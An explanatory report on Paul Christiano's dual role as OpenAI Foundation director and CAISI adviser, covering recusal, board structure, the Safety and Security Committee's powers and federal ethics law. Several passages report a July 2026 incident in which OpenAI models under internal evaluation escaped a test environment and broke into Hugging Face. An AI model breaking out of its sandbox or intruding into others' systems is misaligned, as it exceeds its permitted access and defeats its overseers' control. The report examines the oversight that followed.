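# Safety researchers on AI foundation boards: dual roles, recusal and conflicts of interest

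## The foundation, the company and the government evaluator

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Christiano remained a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates the most capable AI models.

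AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems act against their operators' wishes. The field is small, and companies, universities and governments all want the same experts, so one person can end up with several posts that bear on the same company. Christiano, for example, led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which is the work of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then went into government, where he has worked on model evaluation under two administrations. The OpenAI Foundation listed all of this in its announcement as reasons for appointing him, and added in a footnote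 that he will recuse himself, as an advisor, from OpenAI matters and from model evaluations.

### Conflicts of money and conflicts of duty

A person has a conflict of interest when a second interest or duty could sway, or appear to sway, their judgement in a role. The term describes the person's position and does not imply misconduct. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as that company's case reaches her court, even if she goes on to handle it properly.

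Financial conflicts of interest are the familiar kind. In July 2026 the Foundation added two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to OpenAI's boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible stock market listing in 2027. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that tracks OpenAI's restructuring and is openly critical of it, both men run companies that buy enough from OpenAI for it to profile them as customers on its website. Each would have a financial stake in any decision about the terms on which OpenAI serves big customers.

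A conflict of duty arises when someone owes loyalty, care or confidentiality to two bodies whose needs may conflict, even if no money is involved. A government adviser owes the agency candid advice and must not disclose what companies have told the agency in confidence. A nonprofit's director owes the nonprofit loyalty to its mission and careful oversight of what it controls. Christiano has said that he holds no OpenAI equity, which makes his case primarily a conflict of duty. It may also be a financial conflict, since US ethics law can treat an organisation's financial interests as those of its directors, and the Foundation's are enormous.

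A dual role here means a board seat along with another post whose duties concern the same company. The usual remedy short of resigning is recusal, in which the person keeps the post but takes no part in the matter that raises the conflict.

Independence is harder to define because each rule has its own list of ties that disqualify a director. Most lists cover employment, money and family. A university professor who has never worked for a company will pass nearly all of them, while a chief executive whose firm is a large customer will pass some and fail others. On OpenAI's board, the coalition Not For Private Gain counts only the chief executive, Sam Altman, as an employee or manager, so every other director is independent under a narrow test. Under a broader test that counts customers and investments in the sector, the coalition finds that a majority of directors have ties that could affect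 their judgement.

### How the Foundation controls the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a business under the nonprofit to bring in investors. In 2024 its leaders proposed a new structure that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

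The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, both pushed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 both let a revised plan go ahead on conditions. Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in Delaware, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California. His conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings published a shorter, largely parallel list the next day.

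The restructuring left two bodies. The OpenAI Foundation is the old nonprofit under a new name. OpenAI Group PBC runs the business. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its investors.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the business or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote on directors (with an exception for certain issues of Class B stock) or to change its charter in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

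The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, a power that is separate from its ordinary equity, though people often confuse the two. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. Microsoft, an early investor, held slightly more, with 27% worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025), but it cannot appoint any directors.

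The stake's current size is less certain. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The 26% figure did not include those rights. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the value close to $200 billion. Neither source gives a new percentage. Issuing new shares to investors would have lowered the 26%, and exercising the rights would raise it, so the figure is best read as applying only to October 2025.

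This wealth complicates the Foundation's job as overseer. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit's stake grows in value as OpenAI succeeds as a company, and that the Foundation will pay for its philanthropy out of that stake. The Foundation has the power to hold the company back, but holding back a profitable model could cost it a great deal of money that it would otherwise spend on causes such as disease research. This conflict is institutional and would exist whoever sat on the board.

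The attorneys general addressed this by limiting what the company's directors may consider. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. The rule also covers decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that capacity. It is a remarkable rule for a for-profit company, but it is very hard to check, since nobody outside a boardroom can see why a director made a decision, and OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, mainly because of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is fairly weak evidence of noncompliance, because it shows that safeguards failed but reveals little about what the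 directors considered.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The committee was much weaker at first than it is now. When OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members were Taylor, Altman, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora and the lawyer Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was therefore helping to oversee the safety of his own company's products.

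That arrangement lasted a few months. After a 90-day review, the committee proposed changes in five areas, starting with independent governance for safety and security, and OpenAI adopted them. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* listed D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone as the other members, and reported that the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) described the same power in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

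The October 2025 memorandum put this into an agreement with a state and strengthened the wording. The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees and reviews safety and security practices across OpenAI "with respect to model development and deployment". It can order OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can go as far as stopping the release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would let the model out. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

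OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets the company's risk thresholds and rules for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the associated risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees those decisions.

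Suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds that a new model reaches High in cybersecurity and that its safeguards are good enough, and leadership agrees. The framework then allows OpenAI to release the model, but the memorandum gives the committee real authority, at least on paper, to block the release without showing that anybody misapplied the framework.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority to delay models. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, that the committee had "formally requested" the delay of a model twice. On many other occasions, its requests for more data before a final review delayed a model, and he said that the company had not pushed back when the committee exercised its authority. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, counts it in OpenAI's favour but notes that nobody outside the company knows which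 models were involved or why. Two formal requests could equally mean that the company is careful and has few problems or that the committee seldom asks for delays.

Other parts of the arrangement are not public. The board first granted the committee its authority in a written consent signed on 15 September 2024, and the memorandum quotes only one phrase from it. The approval-right contract had to go promptly to California's Attorney General, but OpenAI has not published it. Without the contract, and with little help from the word "effective", an outsider cannot tell whether the committee must approve each release beforehand or may step in when it chooses.

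It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends before a release. Halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum names. The committee also oversees model development, so it could presumably demand changes to a training run, but the text does not mention stopping one. This matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were under internal evaluation at the time, so there was no release to halt. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation of that incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, which go back to May 2026.

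The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grants. Taylor testified in the same trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation staff and resources free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore have help if the board asked for it, but the helpers would be employees of the company they were checking.

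The memorandum with the California Attorney General also contains terms on independence, separation and notice, some of them with deadlines.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | The chair sits on the Foundation's board only and may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees | From the restructuring |
| Second separate director | At least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair serves on the Foundation's board only | Within one year, so by late October 2026 |
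| Company board | Independent directors form a majority; the company's board itself judges whether a tie could compromise a director | No date |
| Conflict policies | OpenAI has "robust" conflict of interest policies, and only independent directors sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees | No date |
| Training | Directors who sit on both boards take a course on the duties they owe to each | Every year |
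| Change to the committee's authority | The Foundation tells the Attorney General about any material change | In advance, with no set number of days |
| Change of control or mission | The Foundation tells the Attorney General before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | At least 21 days before |
| Public report | The company reports on progress towards its mission | At least once a year |

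These terms mostly concern the separation between the Foundation and the company. The independence test applies to the company's board. No equivalent test applies to the Foundation's board or to ordinary members of the Safety and Security Committee, and no term covers a director who also works for a government agency. A case like Christiano's would fall under OpenAI's conflict of interest policies, whose details OpenAI has not disclosed.

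The notice terms give the Attorney General time to examine a change, and he may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but they do not give him a veto. If he objected and OpenAI went ahead anyway, he would have to go to court, and the memorandum names the Superior Court in San Francisco for disputes. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock altogether. The list of events that trigger the 21 days' notice does not name this, though it would probably count as a change of control.

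A year later, OpenAI described the committee's place in its daily work more loosely. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, the company divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and wrote that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI makes the determination at each stage, and it wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

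This does not contradict the memorandum. A committee can have the right to stop any release and still look closely at only some of them, and it would be unreasonable to expect board members to approve every move of a small model between sandboxes. But "may" is weaker than the wording of the 2025 framework, under which the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The committee also depends on the company to bring it the cases that matter, because it cannot halt a release it does not know enough about. One verb in a blog post is weak evidence of a change in practice, and the writer may have chosen it without much thought, but the contract would settle the question.

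### Two boards with mostly the same people

Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also direct the company, so the Foundation is not the separate, outside body that the memorandum might suggest. According to a count from September 2026, nine people sat on both boards, including Taylor and Altman, and only Kolter and Christiano sat on the Foundation's board alone. If that count is right, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be judging their own work whenever the Foundation reviewed a decision of the company's board. The Foundation can also remove the company's directors, but the people who hold that power would mostly be removing themselves.

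OpenAI chose this arrangement deliberately. Its structure page says that shared directors keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success moving together and avoid "fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. Directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders would, and a nonprofit board that learned of major decisions weeks late would have little control. Critics answer that this kind of oversight is not independent. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked which safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to the CalMatters report carried by Route Fifty, *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

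The overlap between the two boards also affects the committee. The Foundation's board gave the committee its authority by written consent, so it can presumably change that authority if it notifies the Attorney General first. A large majority of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that the committee restrains.

The two attorneys general both asked for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, but their wording differs in a way that affects whether Christiano counts. Jennings's terms require the Foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano's appointment met that condition some weeks before the deadline, since Kolter was already one such director. Bonta's terms require at least one *current* Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board.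 If "current" means a director at the time of the agreement, then someone on both boards had to give up a seat at the company, and a newcomer does not count. OpenAI's structure page fits that stricter reading, because it describes a second Foundation director who will "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. If "current" means anyone in office when the year runs out, Christiano qualifies. The memorandum does not define the word. The looser reading seems to serve the clause's purpose equally well, since either way the Foundation gains one more director with no vote at the company, but the stricter one would also have reduced the number of people on both boards.

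Kolter and Christiano are both non-voting observers on the company's board. Kolter's rights come from his position as committee chair. Under the memorandum, the chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further material shared with them on safety and security. The Foundation announced Christiano's observer seat, but the memorandum does not specify what he may see or attend.

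Observers are meant to close the information gap without giving another person a vote on both boards. A member of the Safety and Security Committee who hears the company discuss its launch plans and competitors has a much better idea of what to ask. But this access also makes a dual role more delicate. A director who saw only the Foundation's papers would know about grants and safety reviews, while an observer at the company's board meetings may also learn about products, finances and dealings with the government, and he carries that knowledge to any other job he holds.

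### What CAISI does

CAISI, known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano's work there has included testing models for capabilities with national security implications and finding ways to reduce the resulting risks.

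The centre works with developers by agreement. In 2024 OpenAI made agreements with the US institute and its British counterpart to research emerging AI safety risks, SD Times reported. The American agreement was voluntary. NIST is not a regulator. It does not license AI models or fine their developers, and a poor result in a NIST evaluation does not by itself keep a model off the market. The memorandum gives no role to CAISI or any other federal agency, so the committee Christiano now sits on has a power over OpenAI's releases that the government body he advises lacks.

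CAISI's findings can still matter to a company, because officials who buy AI systems or write rules for them may rely on its tests, and a developer can cite a good result as evidence that its models are safe. In 2025 OpenAI unsuccessfully urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as meeting the state's own requirements if they worked with CAISI, whose testing is voluntary, or signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

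CAISI is one of several outside bodies that examine OpenAI's models. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) after the Hugging Face incident, in the same week that California sued the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI promised them "deep access" to its internal models and systems, including source code and training data. Unlike these evaluators, which answer to OpenAI under contract, CAISI answers to the government, and that is a large part of why its independence from the companies it tests is worth protecting.

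A government evaluator also learns about more than one developer. Someone who helps test a rival's model may find out what it can do before the public does, and OpenAI's board would value that knowledge when deciding how fast to move. Christiano's conflict of interest therefore extends beyond evaluations of OpenAI's own models, which may be why his recusal covers all of CAISI's model evaluations.

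## What Christiano's recusal covers

The OpenAI Foundation stated Christiano's recusal in a one-sentence footnote to its announcement of 9 September 2026. It wrote that, as a senior technical advisor, he will "recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

No fuller version of the recusal appears to be public. Christiano posted his own *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) the same day, but it mentioned neither CAISI nor the recusal. He wrote that he hoped to bring expertise to the Safety and Security Committee at a critical moment, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The only public promise about his conduct inside a federal agency therefore comes from the organisation whose board he joined.

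### What the footnote rules out

The words "as a Senior Technical Advisor" refer to Christiano's CAISI post, so his recusal applies to his work there. He would stay out of a CAISI staff meeting about a new OpenAI model but would take part like any other member when the Safety and Security Committee discussed the same model.

"All OpenAI-related matters" clearly includes tests of OpenAI's models, CAISI's agreement with the company and any government inquiry into an incident such as the Hugging Face attack. "All model evaluations" therefore adds only evaluations of models from other developers, such as Google or Anthropic.

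The Foundation did not explain why the recusal covers rivals' models, but an evaluator's early knowledge of those models is not the only good reason for it. A harsh finding about a competitor could help OpenAI, whether or not the evaluator intended that. Test methods also carry over between companies. If CAISI staff build a hacking test for a Google model, they will probably run it on OpenAI's models later, so whoever sets the difficulty for Google also sets it for OpenAI. The footnote is stricter here than a recusal from OpenAI's models alone, which would have addressed none of these problems.

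The recusal also takes away a large part of his job, since he can no longer evaluate models. He could still work on mitigations and standards or give general technical advice, as long as the subject is not "OpenAI-related".

On a narrow reading, Christiano's recusal from OpenAI-related matters covers only those in which OpenAI is a party or the main subject. On a broad reading, it also covers any matter whose outcome would affect OpenAI.

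| Invented case at CAISI | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test an OpenAI model | He steps back | He steps back |
| Staff test a Google model | He steps back | He steps back |
| CAISI renegotiates its testing agreement with OpenAI | He steps back | He steps back |
| California asks for technical help with its lawsuit over OpenAI's testing practices | He steps back | He steps back |
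| Staff design a hacking test before choosing which models to run it on | Unclear | He steps back |
| CAISI drafts a security standard for every frontier developer | He takes part | He steps back |
| Commerce officials ask which agency should test models before release | He takes part | He steps back |

Almost everything CAISI does affects OpenAI in some way, so the broad reading would leave Christiano with very little to advise on. The Foundation probably meant something closer to the narrow reading. US ethics law also distinguishes between specific and general matters and may require some of this recusal anyway, but the Foundation did not mention that law in its announcement.

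### Standards and general advice

On the narrow reading, the biggest gap is that the recusal doesn't cover advice on standards and policy. A testing standard can shape what every developer has to do for years, while a single evaluation concerns one model, which its developer may replace within months.

OpenAI has already taken positions on such questions. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in July 2026 that the company backs federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency is another candidate, since an executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing run by that agency. Which agency should check models before release is still an open question. If Commerce officials asked Christiano for his view,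 the conversation need not involve any OpenAI model or evaluation. He would still be advising on a question in which OpenAI has a declared interest, while sitting in on the company's board meetings as an observer.

In his September statement, Christiano urged developers to work towards shared safety standards, and wrote that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. He could now help to shape such standards at OpenAI and then advise on them at CAISI. That might well improve the standards, since few people know both the company's side and the government's. But other companies would have reason to ask whether a rule that suited OpenAI had come from the government or from a director of OpenAI's parent.

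An example from November shows how hard the line would be to draw. Christiano argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was speaking as a private citizen. If he had given the same advice inside CAISI, it would have been general advice about the whole industry, but OpenAI's own security would have been part of the evidence for it. The advice would also have gone against OpenAI's commercial interests, so a gap in the recusal does not always work in the company's favour. The footnote doesn't make clear whether he could give that advice.

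### Documents, colleagues and time

A recused adviser can stay out of every meeting on a rival's model and still read the results in a shared folder. The Foundation did not say whether CAISI has cut off Christiano's access to evaluation files. This matters because one reason to keep him away from rivals' models is to keep their secrets from OpenAI's board, and a recusal without limits on access would only partly serve that purpose.

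Christiano worked on evaluations of frontier models before September, and he presumably remembers what he learned. He can keep that information confidential, but recusal cannot make him forget it when the committee discusses how OpenAI's models compare with other developers' models. This seems a real weakness of the arrangement, though it would remain even if he left CAISI.

Contact with colleagues is harder to regulate than access to files. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduced him as a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, so some of today's evaluators may once have reported to him. They may ask him over lunch how to interpret an odd result, without naming the model. They also know that he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a junior evaluator might hesitate to write a damning report on OpenAI even if Christiano never mentions it.

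The Foundation wrote that he "will" recuse himself but gave no start or end date. Talks about a board seat usually take some time, and a candidate already has a reason to stay on good terms with the organisation. Neither Christiano nor the Foundation has said when the talks started or whether he kept away from OpenAI matters during them. If he left the Foundation's board but stayed at CAISI, it would make sense for him to keep out of OpenAI matters for a while, but the footnote does not require it.

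### Who decides and who checks

Doubtful cases could be decided by Christiano himself, his supervisor at CAISI or an ethics lawyer at the Commerce Department. The choice matters because people tend to be poor judges of their own conflicts. An ethics lawyer would be the most independent of the three, but might not know enough about model testing to see that a general question about test design will affect OpenAI a month later.

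The Foundation published the promise but is poorly placed to check compliance, because it should not be inspecting the internal work of a federal agency. CAISI could check, since it controls its own meetings, files and assignments. However, CAISI, NIST and the Commerce Department do not appear to have issued any statement on the appointment or the recusal, and no ethics agreement seems to be public. That is weak evidence about what happens inside the agency, since officials may well have given Christiano detailed written instructions and seen no reason to publish them. Until they do publish them, outsiders have to trust that he is keeping to the recusal.

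This is awkward because Christiano himself framed the appointment in terms of outside evidence, writing that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". It would be sensible to judge his recusal by the same standard. CAISI could meet most of that standard by publishing a page that lists the subjects he avoids, the files he cannot open and the official who settles doubtful cases, which would not expose any company's secrets.

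### The board side

The Foundation announced no recusal for Christiano from its own board's business. He is a director of the Foundation only, and at the company he is an observer without a vote. Early press reports obscured this by treating the two boards as one. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* placed him on the board of directors of "both OpenAI and its nonprofit". Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* described his position correctly in the text, but its headline used "OpenAI board" as shorthand, as other outlets later did. Christiano also used "the OpenAI board" in the title of his statement, then specified the nonprofit board in the first sentence.

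Christiano has no vote at the company's board meetings, so he could recuse himself there only by leaving the room or declining the papers. But he can take part in decisions on the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and the committee can halt a release.

Suppose CAISI tests a new OpenAI model without Christiano's involvement and sends the company a critical report, and the committee then has to decide whether to delay the model. As a committee member, Christiano would be weighing the work of his own agency colleagues. He might trust it too readily, or he might know from office conversation that the team had doubts it left out of the report. The company's board might also discuss how to respond to a federal proposal on testing while he attends as an observer, and the following week he might work alongside the officials drafting the proposal.

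There is a reasonable case for not extending the recusal to Christiano's board work. CAISI evaluates the most capable models, which are also the ones the committee most needs to examine. If he stepped back from every model CAISI had tested, he would miss many of the decisions the Foundation appointed him to help with. Recusing himself only on the government side also solves the most obvious problem, since he never acts for the government on OpenAI's affairs.

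He could, however, take the narrower step of leaving the room when either board discusses CAISI's findings or the company's dealings with the agency, and take part in everything else. OpenAI's unpublished conflict of interest policies may already require this, but the only public guidance is the footnote, which covers only his advisory post.

### First reactions to the dual role

OpenAI presented Christiano's government job as a strength. Bret Taylor said his experience of "frontier AI safety and standards in government" would strengthen the board's oversight and the committee's work. In its announcement, the Foundation also called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Both judgements come from the organisation that chose him, but the point about expertise is hard to dispute. Part-time directors need somebody who can tell a thorough evaluation from a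 superficial one, and few people have run such evaluations from inside a government.

The first news reports largely treated his government post as a credential. Axios called him an "AI safety official" in its headline, and Raj introduced him as a technology adviser to the US government. Neither article discussed the conflict of interest or mentioned that he had just recused himself from his government evaluation work.

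The objection to the dual role is that it could give industry a say in government policy. This could happen even if Christiano does nothing improper. After a year of board meetings, his sense of what a company can reasonably manage might come more from OpenAI than from anywhere else, and he would bring that sense to CAISI. The footnote addresses the more obvious concern that an OpenAI director would evaluate OpenAI's models, but on the narrow reading it does not cover this kind of influence.

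Christiano's record makes him an unlikely lobbyist. On the day he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That offers some reassurance about him but does little to justify the arrangement, because the next person to hold both posts might be far more comfortable with the company's plans.

Most later criticism has been about other issues. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, asked why someone who expects such harm from AI would serve on an AI company's board at all, an objection that does not depend on Christiano's government work.

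### Whether he still holds the CAISI post

In September the Foundation wrote that Christiano "is" a senior adviser at CAISI. Axios wrote that he "served" as one, but the past tense is almost certainly a slip. If he had left CAISI, he would have had no dual role and the footnote would have been unnecessary. Raj also still described him as a government adviser two days after the appointment.

The evidence from November is mixed. Several outlets described Christiano's jobs when they reported on a public lecture he gave in Toronto that month. Mynet's *OpenAI yönetim kurulu üyesinden uyarı*, a Turkish report that credits SBS News, described him as currently a senior technical adviser at CAISI. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Business Insider, listed his current roles as executive director of the Alignment Research Center and member of the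 Foundation's board. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, called him an OpenAI board member and the centre's founder. Patel listed Christiano's government work only as a past job, but the job named, head of AI safety, appears to predate the advisory one.

None of these writers reported that he had left CAISI, and journalists often shorten biographies. But the Turkish report may have repeated the description from September. He probably still held the post in mid-November, though the evidence is weak. There seems to be no public information about whether he held it in December.

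Patel also described him as the current head of the Alignment Research Center, so any work he does for CAISI is presumably part-time. The federal ethics rules that apply to him depend partly on what kind of appointment he holds and how many days a year he works for CAISI, but neither CAISI nor the Foundation appears to have published those details.

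## US government ethics rules for an adviser who is also a director

Christiano has promised to recuse himself, but the law may already require him to do so for some of the work his promise covers. If he is a federal employee, a criminal statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (18 U.S.C. § 208, 2009), bars him from taking part in government matters that would affect the OpenAI Foundation's finances.

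The Office of Government Ethics, which sets ethics policy for the executive branch, writes the regulations that interpret section 208. Its *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, illustrates each element of the offence with invented cases. The Office has amended the guidance since then, so the dollar limits may be out of date, but the basic tests come from the statute.

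### The elements of section 208

An employee breaks section 208 only if he takes part personally and substantially, as a government employee, in a "particular matter" that is likely to have a direct and predictable effect on a financial interest. He must also know about that interest, which can be his own or that of someone whose interests the law treats as his.

An official takes part *personally* by doing the work or actively supervising a subordinate who does it, and *substantially* by making a contribution that is significant to the matter, even if it doesn't settle the outcome. The statute lists "the rendering of advice" alongside decisions and approvals, so an adviser with no power to approve anything can still break it. In one of the Office's examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company her agency is investigating may tell the investigators how many people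 they can hire, because that is peripheral to the investigation. If a CAISI evaluator asked Christiano over lunch how to read an odd test result, his answer would be much less peripheral, since it could change the finding.

A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or organisations, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them. Contracts, investigations and applications qualify. So does a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies, even if it names none of them. A change to safety rules for every employer in the country does not qualify, because the group is too large and varied. Lawyers call the meat-packing regulation a particular matter of general applicability, as opposed to a matter with specific parties. Several of the lighter rules apply to only one of these two types.

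An effect is *direct* if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the financial interest. The effect can take years to occur, but it can't depend on a chain of speculative or unrelated events. It is *predictable* if there is a real possibility that it will happen. The amount of money doesn't matter at this stage. It also doesn't matter whether the effect is a gain or a loss, because the regulations define a financial interest as the potential for either.

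To illustrate the difference, the Office gives the example of a university researcher who joins a government committee on medical devices. He may help assess a company's heart device even though the company is paying his university to help develop a kidney device, because nothing suggests that the committee's view of the heart device will affect the kidney contract. He could not help assess the kidney device, because the contract requires the university to do more testing if the committee raises problems, which would affect the university's finances.

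A conviction under section 208 can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the employee acted wilfully. Prosecutions seem to be rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a research group that compiles federal enforcement data, appears to list two in the 2026 fiscal year. Most employees probably encounter section 208 when they ask an ethics official for advice.

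### Why owning no shares is not enough

Christiano has no known personal financial interest in OpenAI. In a reply to readers under the LessWrong copy of his September statement, *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he wrote that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still held none. Section 208 covers more than an employee's own assets, so this does not settle the matter.

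It also covers the financial interests of others, including the employee's spouse, minor children and general partners, and any organisation in which he is "serving as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee". The law *imputes* the organisation's interest to the employee, meaning that this interest disqualifies him to the same extent as his own would. Christiano is a director of the Foundation, which owns a large share of OpenAI Group PBC, so he has a disqualifying interest in any government decision that would directly and predictably affect the value of that share.

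The statute applies whether or not the Foundation pays him, because it refers to serving as a director and does not mention pay. The current *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, explicitly count service as a director "with or without compensation", even at a nonprofit, when an agency decides which outside interests an employee must give up.

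A director is supposed to care about the organisation he directs, even if he gains nothing when the shares it holds go up, so the rule may be less harsh than it seems. The Foundation plans to spend the proceeds of its shares on charity, and a conscientious director might find it harder to ignore a loss of several billion dollars to disease research than a small loss in his own brokerage account.

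The Office of Government Ethics exempts some interests that it considers too remote or too small to matter. One exemption covers a situation similar to the adviser's. It lets an employee who is an unpaid director of a charity work on a matter that affects a company whose shares the charity owns. In the Office's example, a Federal Reserve employee who sits on the board of a tree-protection charity may help the Federal Reserve buy a computer company's software, even though the charity's endowment includes stock in that company.

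The Foundation fails at least two of the exemption's conditions. The shares must be publicly traded, and OpenAI's are not. Apart from routine purchases, the charity must deal with the company only as an investor, but the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can halt its releases. A stock market listing would fix only the first problem. The director must also play no part in choosing the charity's investments beyond broad categories, which would be hard to claim for a director whose board controls the charity's main investment.

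The exemptions for small shareholdings don't help an adviser who is also a director either, because they cover only shares that belong to the employee, a spouse or minor children. In 2009 their limits ranged from $15,000 to $50,000.

The Office of Government Ethics created another exemption in *Government Employees Serving in Official Capacity in Nonprofit Organizations* (2013). It allowed employees to work on matters affecting a nonprofit if they sit on its board in an official capacity, meaning as part of their government job. An agency might, for instance, send a scientist to help run a professional society. Nothing suggests that the Commerce Department sent Christiano to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation announced the seat as its own appointment, and he wrote about it as a personal decision.

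Section 208 may also have applied to Christiano before 9 September, because it covers any organisation with which an employee is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about future employment. The ethics rules define employment broadly, so talks about a directorship probably count. If they do, he had to stay out of matters affecting the Foundation's finances once real negotiations began, even though the public recusal has no stated start date.

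### The impartiality rule

The impartiality rule, section 2635.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers conflicts that look bad but do not involve money, or involve it too indirectly for section 208. It applies when an employee knows that someone with whom he has a "covered relationship" is a party to a matter or represents one. If he thinks a reasonable person who knew the facts would question his impartiality, he should stay out of the matter until an agency official clears him to take part.

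An employee has a covered relationship with any organisation that he has served as a director within the past year. Christiano has one with the Foundation, and it would last for a year after he left the board. This partly makes up for the published recusal's lack of an end date and a cooling-off period.

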